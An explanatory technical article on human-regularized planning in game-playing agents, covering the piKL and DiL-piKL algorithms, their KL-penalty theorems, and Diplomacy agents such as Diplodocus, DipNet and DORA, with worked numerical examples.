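# Human-regularized planning and search in game-playing agents

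## Background: imitation, self-play, search and the penalty for leaving human play

Human-regularized planning is a method for building game-playing agents that search for moves with a high expected reward but are penalized for departing from a model of how people play. Researchers at Meta AI, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University introduced piKL, the main family of such algorithms. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in chess, Go, the cooperative card game Hanabi and Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances. Two later agents from Meta, Diplodocus and Cicero, developed the approach furthest in Diplomacy, where Cicero also had to negotiate with people in English.

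Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, so no new method is needed just to beat people at chess. But a sparring partner or an ally in a board game has to do more than win. Similarly, in an example from Jacob and colleagues, a self-driving car at a four-way stop has to fit in with the custom other drivers already have for who goes first.

### One position, three moves

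A *policy* is a rule that gives each available move a probability. One way to get a policy is to train a neural network on records of human games to predict what a person would play. This technique is called behavioral cloning, and the result is an *imitation policy*. For a player choosing among three moves, A, B and C, the imitation policy might give A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. These probabilities describe how people play in such positions, which may not be the best way to play.

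A *value function* estimates how well a player can expect to do from a given position. In chess, it might estimate the probability of winning. Suppose the true probabilities after moves A, B and C are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. A quick estimate could easily miss that C is best, for instance because C gives up a piece and doesn't win it back until four moves later.

*Search* is computation done during play to improve the program's estimates of its possible moves. The program tries a move, follows the likely replies, applies the value function to the positions at the end of those lines and revises its estimate of the move. Monte Carlo tree search, the usual form in Go and in many chess programs, repeats this many times, mostly on lines that look good so far or to which the policy gives a high probability. After enough repetitions, the estimate for C rises to 0.70 and the program plays C.

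Policies and value functions can also come from *self-play*, in which an agent plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned this way without any human games. If C wins more often than A and B, self-play will shift probability toward C, even if people rarely choose it.

### Why imitation is weak and search is strange

An imitation policy usually plays worse than the people it imitates. The best-known example is Maia, a set of chess networks from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). Each network was trained on games from the website Lichess by players in one rating band, and uses no search. According to Jacob and colleagues, the strongest Maia learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but appears to play clearly below that level, except in bullet chess, where people have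 almost no time to think. In Go, imitation agents trained on games by top experts and masters reached at most the middle of the expert range.

The weakest Maia models, by contrast, seem to play better than the players they imitate. Beginners make many different mistakes, and a network that favors the most common move avoids most of them.

The bullet exception suggests that imitation falls short at higher ratings because the network does not calculate. Strong players do, and a network that predicts their moves in a single pass is trained only on the results. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) offers more direct evidence. It supplements Maia-3, a recent predictor of human moves, with the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranks as most likely. On blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. The evaluations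 helped most where the move Maia-3 ranked first had a tactical refutation and the human had avoided it. That pattern is hard to explain unless those players were calculating.

Small errors also compound. An imitator that plays slightly worse than its teacher soon reaches positions that the teacher's games did not contain, where its training is less reliable. This problem is known as covariate shift. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes it for chess networks that imitate a search engine, but the mechanism should be the same with a human teacher.

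Adding search helps with the weakness. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, another chess model trained on human games. A version that always plays its most probable move, without search, lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400. The full system, which searches longer where it expects a human to think longer, matched its opponents' level much better than sampling moves from the policy did: the average mismatch fell from 127 to 49 points on the Elo rating scale. (A 100-point lead on that scale means an expected score of about 64%.)

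Search without a human model optimizes only the chance of winning, with no account of how people play. In the three-move position, it always plays C, a move that nine people in ten would not choose. Jacob and colleagues note that AlphaZero and similar programs often play in ways that humans find hard to understand, even when they can query the program's analysis interactively. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) still describes today's engines as opaque even to experts.

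Making an engine weaker does not make it play more like a human, because the mistakes it makes at shallow search depths are mostly not the ones people make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish to 15 different search depths and used each version to predict the moves of players at various levels. The strongest version was the best predictor, even for fairly weak players.

### The penalty

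Human-regularized planning starts from the imitation policy and lets search pull away from it, at a price. The policy that sets the price is the *anchor policy*, written τ. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, between the agent's policy π and the anchor:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

The sum runs over all moves a. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability of playing that move to the anchor's, weighted by the agent's probability. The sum is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping π and τ generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

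An agent that always plays C has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. If the anchor gave C a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the divergence would be about 6.91, so making the move a hundred times rarer only triples the penalty. If the anchor gives a move zero probability, the penalty for playing it is infinite, and the agent will never play it.

The planner then maximizes expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ is the *anchor strength*. Here are three policies for the example position, with their scores at three settings of λ:

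| Chance of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% (the anchor) | 0.535 | 0 | 0.535 | **0.535** | **0.535** |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.595 | 0.347 | 0.592 | **0.560** | 0.248 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.700 | 2.303 | **0.677** | 0.470 | −1.603 |

With a very small λ, the penalty hardly matters and the agent plays C, as plain search would. With a large λ, the penalty outweighs any gain in reward and the agent copies the anchor. At λ = 0.1, the mixed policy scores best: the agent plays C four times as often as people do but still plays A and B most of the time. These numbers apply only to this example, because the effect of λ depends on the size of the payoffs. If a win counted for 100 points instead of 1, λ would have to be 100 times larger to have the same effect.

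The penalty on C is the same whatever the reason people avoid it. They may have overlooked a good move, or they may be keeping an agreement that other players rely on and that C would break. In chess only the first reason is likely, and an agent that cares about winning should play C, but in a game with allies, playing C could be a serious mistake.

### Games with and without allies

Chess and Go are *two-player zero-sum games*, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With enough computing power, self-play can in principle find such a policy. Its moves may be strange enough to confuse the opponent, but they do not make the agent lose games.

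Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee disappears once the agent needs people's cooperation, no matter how much computing power it has. There may be many workable conventions for cooperating, and humans use only some of them. Language is the clearest example. Agents that learned to talk purely by playing with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English, and an English speaker would find them useless as partners.

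Hanabi is fully cooperative, since all players share one score. Diplomacy is a *mixed-motive game*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In games like these, an agent may score more by playing the way people expect.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, each of the seven players controls one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers. The supply centers a player controls determine how many armies and fleets they can keep, and a player who controls 18 supply centers wins. The only luck is in the draw for countries at the start.

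Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), all units are equally strong, so one army cannot dislodge another by itself. Another unit must *support* it by giving up its own move to add its strength to the attack. If a French army in Gascony supports a French army moving from Marseilles to Burgundy, the attack has a strength of two and dislodges an unsupported German army in Burgundy.

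Units can also support another player's units, which is why players form alliances. The support order has to name the exact move, so if the other player's army goes somewhere else, the support fails and the supporting unit wastes its turn. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Two allies therefore have to settle on the same plan without seeing each other's orders, and either can attack the other instead.

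In *full-press* Diplomacy, players negotiate before each turn. They can talk in private and make any promise, but no promise is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Cicero, reports that much of this talk is about support. *No-press* Diplomacy removes the messages, so players still need allies but can signal their intentions only through their moves.

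Diplomacy also has a large action space. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with only three units has roughly 17,600 combinations to choose from, and six other players choose at the same time. A program cannot examine every combination, so agents commonly use a policy network to shortlist plausible actions before they search.

Many games of Diplomacy end in a draw. The rulebook lets the survivors share a draw equally, but most of the research on these agents uses *sum-of-squares scoring*, which rewards a player for gaining supply centers even when nobody wins outright. A player with C supply centers receives C² divided by the sum of the squares of all players' center counts. If three players survive with 16, 10 and 8 centers, they score 61%, 24% and 15% instead of a third each.

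The seven players' scores in a game of Diplomacy always add up to 100%, so the baseline for comparing results is an even share of 1/7, or about 14.3%. An average of 25% is well above this baseline, though it would be poor in a two-player game. Because the total is fixed, the seven players cannot all gain together, but any two of them can gain at the expense of the rest.

### Measuring likeness to human play

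Researchers test how well a policy predicts people by comparing its predictions with the moves in human games held out of training. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of positions in which the policy's most probable move is the one the human played. Chess researchers often call it move-matching accuracy. The largest Maia-3 model reached 57.1%, which Monroe and colleagues reported in May 2026 as the best result so far.

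No model could predict human moves with 100% accuracy, because different people play different moves in the same position. In the three-move example, even a policy that matched human move frequencies exactly would score only 60%. Percentages from different games are also not comparable. In Diplomacy, a player's full action contains one order for every unit, and Jacob and colleagues counted each order separately.

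*Cross-entropy* takes the whole policy into account. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the move the human played, and lower is better. In the example, the imitation policy's loss is 0.51 if the human plays A, 1.20 for B and 2.30 for C. A policy that gives A 98% and the others 1% each has the same top-1 accuracy, because A is still its most likely move, but its loss is 4.61 whenever someone plays B. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes overconfidence that top-1 accuracy misses. Networks that learn to imitate are trained to minimize cross-entropy, which some papers report as negative log-likelihood. Carlson, for example, found that the engine's evaluations cut negative log-likelihood by 18.5% on the games of players rated above 3000.

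Neither measure shows whether an agent wins or whether people would want it as an ally, and how fully the two capture "humanlike" play is debatable. An agent could predict people well and still lose to them, or beat them at chess and be a poor partner in Diplomacy. Studies of human-regularized planning therefore have to test whether a single agent can be strong, humanlike and a good partner at once. They also have to show how much the penalty contributes to each of these qualities, since the same agents also rely on human data, trained value functions and search.

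## The piKL algorithm and what has been proved about it

In the three-move example the expected rewards were fixed numbers. In Diplomacy, the reward for a move depends on the orders that six other players write at the same moment, so a planner has to predict their moves as well as choose its own. piKL handles both tasks by giving every player in its model, including the agent's opponents, their own penalized objective. For player i, it is

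U_i(π) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ_i · KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected reward and π_−i denotes the other players' policies. The planner models the other players as people who look for good moves but mostly play as people usually do.

### The best policy when the rewards are known

Suppose the other players' policies are fixed, so that each action a has a known expected reward Q(a). The policy that maximizes the objective is then

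π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, take the logarithm of the formula and substitute it into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* scores higher than every other policy.

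The formula is easier to interpret as a rule about odds. For two actions a and b,

π*(a) / π*(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) · exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ)

The anchor sets the starting odds, and each increase of λ in a's reward advantage multiplies the odds in its favor by e (about 2.72).

Take three actions with anchor probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and expected rewards of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40. People usually play the worst action and rarely play the best. The planner's policy depends on λ as follows, with the KL divergence in nats, its unit when the logarithm is natural:

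| λ | Weights τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) | Policy | Expected reward | KL from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the anchor) | – | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.774, 0.290, 0.075 | 0.68, 0.26, 0.07 | 0.132 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 1.90, 1.12, 2.73 | 0.33, 0.19, 0.47 | 0.252 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 15,400; 817,000; 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.400 | 3.00 |

At λ = 1, the agent plays almost exactly as people do. The third action becomes more likely than the first when λ falls below about 0.114, the point at which its 0.30 advantage in reward offsets being 14 times rarer in human play. At λ = 0.01, the third action is about 14 billion times as likely as the second.

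An action with zero anchor probability has zero weight at any λ above zero, so the agent still never plays it. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a barrier that restricts a policy to the actions its anchor supports. The paper extends this description to actions with anchor probabilities close to zero, but for those the barrier depends on λ. If the anchor gave the third action a probability of one in a million, the agent would play it about twice in 100,000 turns at λ = 0.1, but nearly every time at λ = 0.01.

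Neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, so in Diplomacy the hard limit on what an agent can choose comes from its shortlist of actions. piKL-HedgeBot, the Diplomacy agent that Jacob and colleagues built, considers at most 30 actions per player, which it samples from the imitation policy. It cannot choose an action outside that list, however good.

### piKL-Hedge step by step

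In a real turn Q is unknown, because the value of each action depends on what the other players do, and their best actions depend on the agent's. piKL-Hedge handles this by simulating the same turn many times and adjusting every player's policy along the way. It modifies Hedge, an older algorithm for *regret minimization*. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned against the others' actions than the player actually earned.

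Each repetition has three steps:

1. Every player computes a policy from the results so far. In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the probability of action a is proportional to exp((Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)). Q(a) is now the average reward that a would have earned in the repetitions so far, and κ is a number that shrinks toward zero.
2. Every player samples an action from that policy.
3. Every player works out what each action on its list would have earned against the actions the others just sampled, and updates the averages. In Diplomacy, a value network supplies these rewards by evaluating the resulting position.

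After the last repetition, the algorithm averages each player's policies over all repetitions, and the agent samples its real move from its own average policy.

In early repetitions κ is large, so the players try many different actions. As κ approaches zero, the formula in the first step becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). This is the best policy from the previous section, with average rewards in place of known ones. With λ = 0, the anchor has no effect and the algorithm is ordinary Hedge.

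The averaging matters because the players' latest policies may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors without a penalty, a player who leans toward rock drives the opponent toward paper, which then drives the first player toward scissors. The latest policies keep cycling, but their averages approach one third for each action.

Jacob and colleagues proved that with a small enough step size (which controls how fast κ shrinks), a player's total regret after T repetitions grows no faster than the logarithm of T, so regret per repetition goes to zero. This holds for any number of players, whatever the others do. The regret is measured on the penalized objective, though, so the player is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy only when both scores include the penalty for departing from the anchor.

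### How far the agent can move from the anchor

The penalty weight λ limits the distance from the anchor. Copying the anchor incurs no penalty, so departing from it is worthwhile only if the extra reward covers the penalty, λ · KL. The extra reward cannot exceed D, the range of possible payoffs, so the KL divergence of a worthwhile policy from the anchor cannot exceed D/λ.

The theorem from Jacob and colleagues makes this precise for the averaged policy in a game with any number of players:

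KL ≤ (D + R/T) / λ

R is the total regret after T repetitions, so R/T shrinks with more computation. The proof shows only that D/λ is an upper bound on the divergence in the limit, although the theorem is worded as if the divergence converges to D/λ. The actual divergence can be much smaller. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound at λ = 0.1 is 10 nats, while the divergence in the worked example was 0.77 nats.

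A limit of ten nats is already loose, since it would allow an agent to always play an action that people choose once in 22,000 turns. At λ = 0.0001, the bound is 10,000 nats and the theorem guarantees almost nothing, because the divergence can never exceed the logarithm of 1/τ, where τ is the anchor probability of the rarest action on the list. That maximum is 3.0 nats if the probability is 5% and 13.8 nats if it is one in a million.

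In practice, Bakhtin and colleagues had Diplodocus choose its moves at λ = 0.0001 on every turn but the first, in a game where scores run from 0 to 1. At that λ, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000. The anchor therefore determines the choice between actions only when the value network gives them almost exactly equal values. Diplodocus may still play much like a person, for example because people often choose strong moves, but the penalty on its own moves doesn't ensure this, so researchers have to measure how humanlike its play is.

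### Equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games

The second theorem from Jacob and colleagues concerns how much strength an agent gives up to stay close to the anchor. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game use piKL-Hedge, their average policies approach an equilibrium of the penalized game, where each player's payoff includes the penalty. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

An equilibrium of the penalized game is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Suppose one player could gain g in plain reward by switching to another policy. Switching does not increase that player's payoff in the penalized game, so the penalty on the new policy must be at least g. That penalty is at most λ · B, where B is the logarithm of 1/τ for the action least likely under the anchor. Neither player can therefore gain more than λ · B in plain reward by switching.

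If the rarest action has a probability of 5%, B is 3.0. At λ = 0.01, an opponent's best reply could then gain at most 0.03, which is small if payoffs run from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.30. If the rarest action instead has a probability of one in a million, the limit at λ = 0.1 is 1.38, so the theorem guarantees nothing because the limit exceeds the payoff range.

The two theorems are never informative at the same λ. The bound on distance from the anchor, D/λ, improves on the trivial limit B only if λ · B is greater than D, while the equilibrium bound is useful only if λ · B is less than D. Proving that an agent is close to human play therefore requires a different value of λ from proving that it is hard to beat. An agent can still be both in practice, because these are worst-case bounds, and the worked example shows how loose they can be.

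Jacob and colleagues illustrated the tradeoff in Colonel Blotto, a game where two players each distribute 10 coins over three fields. The player who puts more coins on a field wins it, and the player who wins the most fields wins the game. For convenience, they used an anchor that gives every distribution of coins the same probability. As λ increased, piKL-Hedge's policy moved closer to this anchor and lost more to an opponent who played the best reply.

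### Quantal response equilibrium

With a uniform anchor like the one in the Blotto example, τ(a) is the same for every action and cancels out, leaving each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ). In two-player zero-sum games, piKL-Hedge then converges to a *quantal response equilibrium*. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this concept in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes, but make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In this equilibrium, each player's error rates are consistent with the others'.

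A human anchor adds information about which mistakes people tend to make. In the worked example at λ = 0.1, a uniform anchor would give the three actions probabilities of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.88, while the human anchor gave 0.33, 0.19 and 0.47. The quantal response model cannot represent people's habit of playing the first action because it uses only the action's low reward.

### DiL-piKL: a population of players

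Using a single λ models every player as equally attached to the anchor policy. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution over λ and called the resulting algorithm DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each iteration, every simulated player draws a λ from the distribution, computes the policy for that λ and samples an action from it. The algorithm is otherwise the same as piKL-Hedge.

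The distribution can be thought of as a population of player types. The higher a type's λ, the more it plays from habit rather than calculation. An opponent's type is hidden, so the planner plans against the mixture. Diplodocus gave equal weight to four values of λ: 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. On the first turn it used higher values, from 0.01 to about 0.32, to make its openings more varied and more like people's.

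The mixture can also describe patterns of error that a single λ cannot. If two actions are equally common in human play but one is worse by 0.001, the four-type mixture predicts that players choose the worse one 31% of the time. If it is worse by 0.3, a serious blunder, the mixture predicts 1.2%, nearly all of it from the type with λ = 0.1. A single λ would have to be about 0.00125 to match the 31% figure. At that value the predicted probability of the blunder is around 1 in 10¹⁰⁴, which would leave a planner badly prepared for the blunders people make.

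### One λ for predicting, a lower one for acting

piKL-Hedge in its original form uses the same λ to predict other players and to choose the agent's own move. But a good model of how people play isn't necessarily a good way to play against them, or with them. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore separated the two. Their planner uses the whole distribution of λ to predict what the players will do, and then picks the agent's own action at a fixed low λ. The other players in the simulation respond as if the agent were an ordinary member of the population, since real opponents wouldn't know its true type either.

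The choice of the two values covers several familiar kinds of agent:

| λ for predicting others | λ for acting | Resulting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Copies the imitation policy |
| Very high | Very low | Plays the best response to the imitation policy |
| Very low | Very low | Plays an equilibrium without regard to human habits |

Diplodocus falls between these extremes. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that this is better than playing the best response to the imitation policy, because people make fewer terrible moves than the imitation policy does. An agent that trains against the imitation policy can learn to rely on errors that real opponents don't make.

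An agent can follow human conventions even when the penalty for breaking them is almost zero. In a small example, two allies must each choose plan X or plan Y without talking. They earn 0.5 each if both choose X, 0.6 each if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. People choose X 90% of the time.

A planner that uses a high λ to model its partner predicts that the partner will choose X about 90% of the time. Choosing X is then worth about 0.45 and choosing Y about 0.06, so the agent plays X even if its own λ is 0.0001. If the planner instead used λ = 0.0001 for both players, the simulated pair could easily settle on Y, which is worth more when both players choose it. An agent that then played Y with a human partner would score 0.06 on average.

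This partly makes up for the penalty being the same regardless of why people avoid a move. With separate values of λ, the agent can play a strong move that people overlook, while the predicted behavior of its partners gives it a reason to keep to a shared plan. However, the prediction covers only the current turn. If breaking an agreement would make an ally hostile three turns later, the planner can account for that only if the value network has learned to rate the resulting position lower.

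### What the DiL-piKL theorems add

Bakhtin and colleagues proved a regret bound for each type in the population. Like the earlier result, it holds in games with any number of players and guarantees that total regret grows at most logarithmically in T. It also removes the earlier restriction on the step size. The logarithmic bound becomes useless for types with a very small λ because it contains a factor of 1/λ, but a suitable step size gives these types regret that grows with √T.

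These bounds are still loose at the scale of an actual search. In training, Diplodocus ran 256 repetitions per turn with 50 candidate actions for each player. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and the most favorable step size, the bound for a low-λ type allows an average regret of about 0.12 per repetition, nearly as much as an even share of the score in Diplomacy, which is about 0.14. The theorems also assume that κ shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of repetitions so far, but in the experiments it shrank more slowly, as 1/√t.

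A stronger result, known as *last-iterate convergence*, holds for two-player zero-sum games. As the number of repetitions grows, the players' latest policies converge with probability 1 to an equilibrium, so there is no need to average them. This is the unique Bayes–Nash equilibrium in which each type plays its best penalized response to the average policy of the opposing population. The penalty makes this convergence possible by pulling each policy back toward a fixed policy, which damps the kind of cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors.

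Several papers from 2026 extend this theory to *offline learning*, where the algorithm must estimate payoffs from a fixed set of recorded games. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) shows that the last iterate of penalized self-play converges in two-player zero-sum games with a single decision. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for zero-sum games with many turns, using an update closely related to piKL's.

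The bound suggests that a small λ may require much more computation. For a single turn with payoffs between 0 and 1 and an anchor that gives its rarest action a probability of 5%, it guarantees a divergence of at most 1 nat from the equilibrium after about 6,100 repetitions at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.0001, it gives the same guarantee after about 3.6 billion repetitions.

Chen and colleagues also report that the error from having only n recorded games falls in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n in earlier work. This would be a large improvement, but the theorem's condition on λ, as printed, requires every action that the anchor ever plays to have a probability of more than 0.77. Two actions in the same position can't both meet that requirement, so the theorem covers only anchors that always play one particular action in each position. This rules out almost every useful anchor, including imitation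 policies trained on human games. The convergence result does not depend on this condition.

### What carries over to seven players

The bounds on KL divergence and regret hold for seven players. The results on approximate Nash equilibrium and last-iterate convergence do not, because their proofs require one player's gain to equal the other's loss. Diplomacy doesn't meet this requirement even though its total score is fixed, since any two players can still gain together.

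The penalized version of a game with allies may have more than one equilibrium. The plan-X-or-Y game has at least two at λ = 0.1. If the partner almost always plays X, the best penalized policy is to play X more than 99% of the time. If the partner almost always plays Y, the best policy is to play Y about 98% of the time, even though the anchor favors X by nine to one. The anchor can still influence which equilibrium the simulated players reach.

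For general games with many players, low regret guarantees only that the overall pattern of play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed policy. It is weaker than Nash equilibrium because the players' actions may be correlated.

The difference matters when an agent samples its move from an averaged policy. Suppose the two simulated allies both play X in half of the repetitions and both play Y in the other half. They earn 0.55 on average, and neither would gain by committing to one plan. If they instead sample independently from their averaged policies, which are each 50% X and 50% Y, they choose different plans half of the time and earn only 0.275 on average. Bakhtin and colleagues note, as an empirical observation rather than a theorem, that Hedge often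 comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, study games with any number of players and a KL penalty for each. They point out that computing a Nash equilibrium in such games is PPAD-complete, so computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm for it. Their practical algorithm is designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. The algorithm's update is the piKL-Hedge formula with κ set to zero and expected rewards in place of sampled ones.

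The amount of data required for Chen and Zhang's guarantee depends heavily on λ, because their bounds contain a factor of exp(m/λ), where m is the number of players. For seven players, this factor is about 1,100 at λ = 1 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ at λ = 0.1. No collection of human games could be large enough to offset the second figure, and Diplodocus acts at a λ a thousand times smaller than 0.1.

Stronger results are possible if the game has a special structure. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) considers games with a *potential function*, a single quantity that tracks every player's incentives. When one player changes strategy, the change in this quantity matches that player's gain to within an error α. In these games, KL-regularized learning can find an approximate Nash equilibrium efficiently, even with many players. Every finite game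 fits this description for some α, but the guarantee is only useful if α is small compared with the payoffs.

There is little reason to expect a small α in Diplomacy, because guessing games like the following come up constantly. An attacker can strike one of two provinces, and a defender can guard only one. The attacker earns 1 for hitting the open province, and the defender earns 1 for guarding the right one. From any starting point, the players can take turns switching provinces, each gaining 1 by doing so, and after four switches both are back where they began. The potential function must then return to its original value even though the gains add up to 4, so the error α is at least 1, the entire payoff range.

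*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends last-iterate convergence to any number of players, but only if each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player interactions and all players' payoffs add up to zero. Support orders in Diplomacy violate the first requirement. If Italy supports a French attack on a German army, the result depends on all three players' orders and can't be split into a result between France and Germany and another between Italy and Germany.

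## Why agents trained by self-play fail with human partners

Self-play needs no human games and has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but a Diplomacy agent trained this way without a human anchor can fail with human partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) explain why in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

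1. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, no equilibrium policy loses on average, so it does not matter which one self-play finds.
2. Games that reward cooperation can have several equilibria that do not mix. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible if players who follow different ones are no longer in equilibrium.
3. People use only some of the possible conventions.
4. Self-play rewards an agent for scoring well with copies of itself. The copies share a convention whichever one it is, so nothing in the training favors the human one.

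If all four hold, extra computing power makes an agent better at its own convention but no likelier to adopt the human one.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must choose the left or the right side. Each earns 1 if they choose the same side and loses 5 if they don't, because they crash. Self-play starts with a policy close to 50–50. If the policy leans slightly to the left, driving on the left pays slightly more, so training strengthens the lean until the agent always drives on the left. A slight lean to the right would have grown in the same way. For an agent that drifts left, the average payoffs are:

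| Policy | With a copy of itself | With people who drive on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% left (partly trained) | −1.88 | −2.60 |
| 100% left (fully trained) | 1.00 | −5.00 |

Judged by its training score, the agent is improving. Its score with people gets worse over the same period.

If one convention earns a higher reward than the others, more computing power may help self-play find it, but people may not use it, as in the plan-X-or-Y example.

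The argument does not prove that self-play will fail in any particular game. Self-play succeeded in six-player poker, which also lacks the two-player guarantee, and Bakhtin and colleagues attribute that success to how adversarial the game is. Only experiments can show how many incompatible conventions a game has and how far self-play ends up from human play.

### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

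Lerer and Peysakhovich ran experiments in three small simulated environments. In the first, 10 cars on a grid earned a reward of 1 for each destination they reached and lost 5 for each collision with another car. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A car did well in its own group but worse in a group with the other convention.

In the second, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. There are 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol (20 × 19 × 18), and agents from separate training runs could not understand each other.

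The third was a stag hunt, in which an agent earned 1 for collecting a plant alone, while two agents who reached a stag at the same moment earned 5 each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because going for the stag earns nothing unless the partner goes too. Self-play can therefore miss a convention that gives everyone a higher reward if that convention is hard to discover.

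One proposed remedy, observationally augmented self-play, also trains the agent to assign a high probability to a few recorded actions from the group it will join. In the traffic game, 20 recorded actions, two for each car, were enough, although imitating them alone did not produce a competent driver. So few can be enough because they only have to indicate which convention the group uses, while the agent learns the skill through self-play.

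All the partners in these experiments were trained agents, and the method assumes that the group already plays an equilibrium. Human Diplomacy players make mistakes, so the assumption can hold only approximately for them.

### Self-play after imitation

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a policy called DipNet to imitate human play from more than 150,000 games, then continued its training by self-play. Its skill rating was similar before and after self-play (28.1 and 27.4), but the two versions cooperated differently.

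To measure cooperation, Paquette and colleagues counted how many of a player's support orders went to other players' units. They called such an order effective if the supported attack or defense would have failed without it.

| Players | Support orders given to other players | Share of those that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no-press games | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
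| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, the agent offered help more often, but the share of its support orders that effectively helped others fell from about 0.75% to 0.48%.

The same agent played all seven countries in these games, so a clash of conventions cannot explain the decline in cooperation. This makes the case closer to the stag hunt than to the driving example. Paquette and colleagues compare it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where simple reinforcement learning also fails to produce cooperation.

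The training method may be part of why self-play agents fail with human partners. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) instead retrains a policy on sampled actions that do well against the other players' likely moves. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the resulting agent was stronger than a pure imitation agent, both when one copy played against six imitators and when six copies played against one.

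### DORA: Diplomacy without human data

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, removed human data altogether. Their agent, DORA, starts with random networks and repeats the following steps on each turn of its training games:

1. A policy network proposes up to 50 candidate actions for each player.
2. An algorithm called regret matching, a relative of Hedge, simulates the turn 256 times to find an approximate equilibrium among the candidates. A value network scores the resulting positions.
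3. The program looks for good actions that the policy network missed. It takes strong candidates, changes the orders of a few neighboring units to make 1,000 variants, and adds the best variant if it clearly improves on the equilibrium. It then computes the equilibrium again.
4. The agents usually play the equilibrium policy and sometimes a random candidate. Training moves the policy network toward that equilibrium and the value network toward its expected scores.

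The third step adapts a method called *double oracle*, the "DO" in DORA. This step matters because good actions can be extremely rare. In one position from a game against a person, only two of Austria's more than four million legal actions could dislodge a French army and block its retreat to the east.

DORA did very well in France vs. Austria, a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules. It played 26 games against five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked player on webdiplomacy.net. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck in DORA's own random choices, its overall average was 78%.

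DORA was stronger than the best humans, but an agent trained specifically to exploit it beat it in 90.5% of games. It was therefore still far from the unbeatable policy that self-play approaches in theory.

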